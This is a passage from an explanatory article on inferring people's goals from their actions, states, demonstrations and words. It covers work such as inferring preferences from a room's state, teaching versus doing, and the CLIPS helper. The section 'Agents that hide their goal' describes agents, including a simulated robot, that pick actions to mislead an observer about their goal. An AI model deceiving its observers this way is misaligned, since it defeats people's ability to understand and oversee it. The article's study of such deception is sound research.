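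Standard models of goal inference exclude this case by requiring β to be at least zero. Allowing only final-state goals also excludes a desire to perform or avoid particular actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions *normative assumptions* and argue that an observer can't learn them from behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data. Earlier work they describe inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. This was possible because the observer considered only a few ways of planning badly.

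Assuming the agent is approximately rational therefore answers the extreme form of the argument but not a milder form. When the woman moved a bowl and then took a plate from a drying rack, the probability that she wanted the bowl on the counter ranged from 0.39 to 0.82, depending on what the observer assumed about her knowledge and care.

### Working backwards from a single state

Sometimes an observer arrives too late to see any actions. A guest who enters the kitchen after the woman has finished sees a plate on the table and a bowl on the counter, and has to imagine how they got there. The likelihood of a goal is then a sum over possible pasts:

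P(state | goal) = [the sum of P(trajectory | goal) over every trajectory that ends in that state]

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used this idea to infer the preferences of a person called Alice from the state in which a robot finds her home. In one simulated room, an unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor. If Alice didn't care about it, many of her possible routes would have broken it, so the program infers that she wants it intact. When the robot has to cross the room, it goes around the vase even though its instructions don't mention vases.

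The program can thus infer a condition that was true from the start and that Alice kept true. The evidence can be strong because one state may reflect a long history. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on half of her trips across the room. If the vase is intact after one trip, the evidence favors her caring about it by two to one, and after ten trips by about a thousand to one.

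In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The program inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she wanted fewer batteries, because either desire would have led to nearly the same state. Using a battery was only her means of running the train, but the error did no harm because the robot put the remaining battery in the train, as Alice wanted.

The program failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. No sensible path would have broken the vase, so its survival was not evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. A rule against changing anything would have saved this vase, but it also discouraged the robot from replacing the battery.

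These programs were given the rules of the simulated world and the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this information with learned models. Its program could reproduce a skill in a simulated robot, given a single state from a skilled performance.

A snapshot from the middle of a task is harder to interpret, because the observer knows neither where the agent came from nor where it is going. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along the path. Suppose someone has entered a corridor from the left and is in the third square. If they are walking straight to their goal, the full path is four squares long for one possible goal and twelve for another. The snapshot has a probability of 1/4 under the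 nearer goal and 1/12 under the farther one, so it favours the nearer goal by three to one.

An earlier method simulated complete trips and kept those that passed through the observed position. Even on a grid of 49 squares, it needed more than 300,000 simulated trips for each goal. Chandra and colleagues got comparable results with ten. Their program starts at the observed position and works forwards to the goal and backwards to possible starting points, so every trip it simulates passes through that position. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most of the light from a lamp never reaches the camera.

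A guest who sees only the final state of the kitchen can't tell where the bowl started. But the strength of the evidence that the woman wanted it on the counter depended on that starting place, ranging from no evidence to a ratio of 40 to 1.

### A second demonstration

An observer that watches the woman twice can learn much more if the bowl starts in a different place the second time. If the prior odds are nine to one against the larger goal, which includes the bowl being on the counter, one demonstration with the bowl in front of the plate raises that goal's probability to 0.31.

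The table shows what a second demonstration adds. As before, the bowl can go in four equally easy places. A woman who wants only the plate moves the bowl needlessly one time in twenty. Suppose also that a woman with the larger goal forgets the bowl one time in twenty if it isn't in her way.

| Where the bowl starts the second time | What she does | Evidence from the second demonstration | Probability of the larger goal after both |
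|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the plate again | Moves it to the counter | 4 to 1 for the larger goal | 0.64 |
| In front of the plate again | Moves it somewhere else | Almost rules out the larger goal | Close to 0 |
| Off to one side | Moves it to the counter, then takes the plate | 38 to 1 for the larger goal | 0.94 |
| Off to one side | Leaves it and takes the plate | 19 to 1 against the larger goal | 0.02 |

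(The third ratio was 40 to 1 in the earlier calculation, which didn't allow her to forget the bowl.)

The observer will learn a lot from another demonstration if the bowl is off to one side, whatever the woman does. If the bowl is in front of the plate again and she has the larger goal, she will use the counter again, and the observer will still be unsure.

Even the 0.64 may be too high, because it assumes that a woman who doesn't care about the bowl chooses where to put it independently each time. Many people repeat what they did before. Suppose half of the women who want only the plate always put the bowl in the same place. The probability that such a woman uses the counter twice is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/16, or about 0.16. The two demonstrations then favour the larger goal by only 6.4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and its posterior is 0.42. If the counter is also much closer than the other places,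 a second demonstration adds almost no evidence.

Moving the bowl avoids both problems, because neither habit nor a nearby counter gives her a reason to touch a bowl that isn't in the way. A second demonstration is informative when the candidate goals predict different actions. Painting the kitchen would also change the starting state, but both goals would predict the same actions as before.

The demonstrations must also share a goal. Three demonstrations of the same task helped the robot system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* considerably. Doering and colleagues' network gained much less from seeing a pedestrian's other trips, probably because the pedestrian could have a different destination each time.

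### Choosing what the agent has to do

Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to square x, passing square y when it can. An observer can't tell from this whether the agent cares about y, but can find out by moving the walls. In one arrangement, the agent prefers y if x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, so the observer also learns something about how much more it values x than y.

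They then ask how quickly an observer could learn the agent's reward by choosing its environments. With complete control, the observer can offer direct choices:

1. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state or switch to its partner. One environment can include every pair, so a world with 16 states needs four rounds to find the best state, like a knockout tournament. Four more rounds find the worst.
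2. In each remaining state, it lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.
3. It adjusts the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possible values each time. After seven rounds, it knows the value of every state to within about 1% of the difference between best and worst.

That makes 15 environments in this example. In general, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the acceptable error.

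Nobody can rearrange a real kitchen so freely. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh choose the one that will rule out the most possible rewards even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that this strategy does nearly as well as the best possible one while using only modestly more environments. In their test on a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even the best method that saw only one maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

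Using the same approach, an observer in the kitchen would move the bowl to one side. With the bowl there, even the less informative result gives a ratio of 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 when the bowl blocks the plate.

The proof assumes an optimal agent, but it holds whether the observer sees the agent's choice in every state or only a trajectory from each environment. Noise can make a reward easier to identify, because an agent that follows a softmax rule makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for agents of this general type, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. In practice, the observer would need many demonstrations to estimate how often the agent makes each mistake.

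### Demonstrations meant to teach

People act differently when they know someone is learning from them. A person cooking chicken for dinner may wash their hands quickly, while a person teaching the recipe may do it slowly and in full view. This example comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which compared people performing a task with people showing it to someone else.

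In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a small grid. For two of the goals, one of the shortest routes made it clearer where the person was going. People showing the goal to a partner took that route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. Those showing the goal did this even though reaching it would have been enough to identify it.

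In the second experiment, coloured tiles either were safe or took away points. People who were teaching which tiles were safe often walked back and forth over the safe ones. On average, they returned 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task, but both groups earned about the same number of points. A standard learning program inferred the tiles' values better from the teaching demonstrations, although it had no information about the demonstrators' intentions.

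An observer that does know can learn even more. In Ho and colleagues' model, a teacher favours demonstrations that would lead an ordinary observer to the right answer. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants only the plate on the table, and the bowl is in front of it. She imagines a learner who gives the two goals equal priors. The learner will give her true goal a probability of 0.2 if she puts the bowl on the counter, and 1 if she puts it in any of the other three places. If she chooses places in proportion to these probabilities, she uses the counter with probability 0.2 ÷ 3.2, or 1/16.

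A teacher with the larger goal always uses the counter. If the observer knows that the woman is teaching, seeing her use it favours the larger goal by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which is as much evidence as two independent ordinary demonstrations would give. With the nine-to-one prior, the posterior probability of the larger goal is 0.64.

But if she isn't teaching, the correct posterior is still 0.31, and the observer will have chosen the wrong goal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that wrongly assuming that someone is teaching can never work out better than wrongly assuming that they aren't. The proof covers any task in which both parties want the same result:

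- A teacher's actions are at least as helpful to an ordinary observer as an ordinary agent's actions. The ordinary observer therefore does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary agent.
- The ordinary observer makes the best possible use of an ordinary agent's actions. It therefore does at least as well with that agent as an observer that expects teaching.

In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person still takes the pavement half the time, but a teacher always walks on the grass. After seeing the person take the pavement, an observer that starts with equal priors and doesn't expect teaching assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed. An observer that expects teaching assigns zero, which is far too confident if the person was just going for a walk.

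Milli and Dragan tested this with the coloured-tile demonstrations. As the proof predicts, the program that wrongly assumed people were teaching did worse than the one that wrongly assumed they weren't. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the program that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the other, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the performance of a program that assumes everyone is teaching. Estimating each person's tendency to teach didn't solve the problem. A model that predicted people's actions better did not necessarily infer their goals better.

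An observer may infer the goal more accurately with a separate sign that the demonstrator is teaching, such as eye contact, which influenced what infants copied in an experiment by Király and colleagues.

### Agents that hide their goal

An agent that can predict what an observer will conclude can also mislead that observer. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra and colleagues use a simulated viewer to design animations of a robot and a weaker character, a cube of cheese. To create a plot twist, their program searches for actions that make the viewer believe during the first half that the robot is helping, and during the second that it is hindering. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese towards the cheese's goal square, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall.

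An observer who saw only the first half of a deceptive robot's trajectory would confidently infer the wrong goal, because a helpful robot would have acted the same way up to that point. The observer can only consider in advance how likely the robot is to deceive.

The same method can make a goal clearer. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to identify the relationship between two characters in animations made this way as in animations where the characters simply pursued their goals.

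If the observer sees the whole trajectory and the agent succeeds, a final-state goal is harder to hide because its conditions must be true at the end. But the agent can make other conditions true as well. A woman who wants only a plate on the table can add a fork and a glass so that an observer who expects her to act efficiently will infer that she wanted all three. This deception requires two extra trips to the cupboard, so a penalty for effort makes elaborate deception less likely unless the agent has a strong reason to hide its goal.

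### Adding words and questions

People often say only part of what they want and expect their actions to make the rest clear. For example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" They don't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a helper that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for themselves and the helper, and mentions a few of its important steps. For each candidate goal, a planner estimates how likely the person's actions are, and a language model estimates how likely their words are given the planned steps. CLIPS multiplies these likelihoods and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

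CLIPS leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, if it stood still while waiting for more evidence, it might infer that standing still was part of the person's plan and that the person needed no help.

The tests used 30 gem-maze problems with four possible goals and 25 household problems with 6 to 12. The table shows the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

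| Evidence | Gem mazes | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the mazes, people given the same actions and words averaged 0.67, and GPT-4V averaged 0.29. With a helper that used only actions, the whole task took 68% longer than with CLIPS in the mazes and 30% longer in the household.

The instructions clearly added information that the actions lacked. But the researchers wrote the problems to test ambiguous instructions, so the low scores for actions alone don't show how much people's actions usually reveal. The helping tests also used a simulated planner instead of a real person, and it generally acted as if the helper would follow a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes.

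CLIPS can't ask questions, but its developers suggest adding that ability as a next step. A good question is one whose answer depends on which of the leading goals is correct. After the first kitchen demonstration, the observer could ask the woman whether she wants the bowl on the counter. If she answers correctly 95% of the time, her answer has a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, so the probability that she wants it there rises from 0.31 to 0.89 if she says yes and falls to 0.02 if she says no. In the cooking tests by Ghose and colleagues, a robot identified the dish more accurately when it could ask questions.

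The observer still has to interpret the answer. People may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can influence what they say, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes. A woman who hadn't thought about the bowl might say yes only because the counter seems a reasonable place for it.

Words also depend more than actions on both people seeing the scene the same way. *Show or Tell?* compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration in a cooperative game. Differences in how teacher and learner perceived the scene reduced the effectiveness of language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. If the woman says "leave the blue bowl where it is" to someone who can't tell blue from green, showing which bowl she means may work better. But she would probably need words to explain that she wants it there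 only on Sundays.
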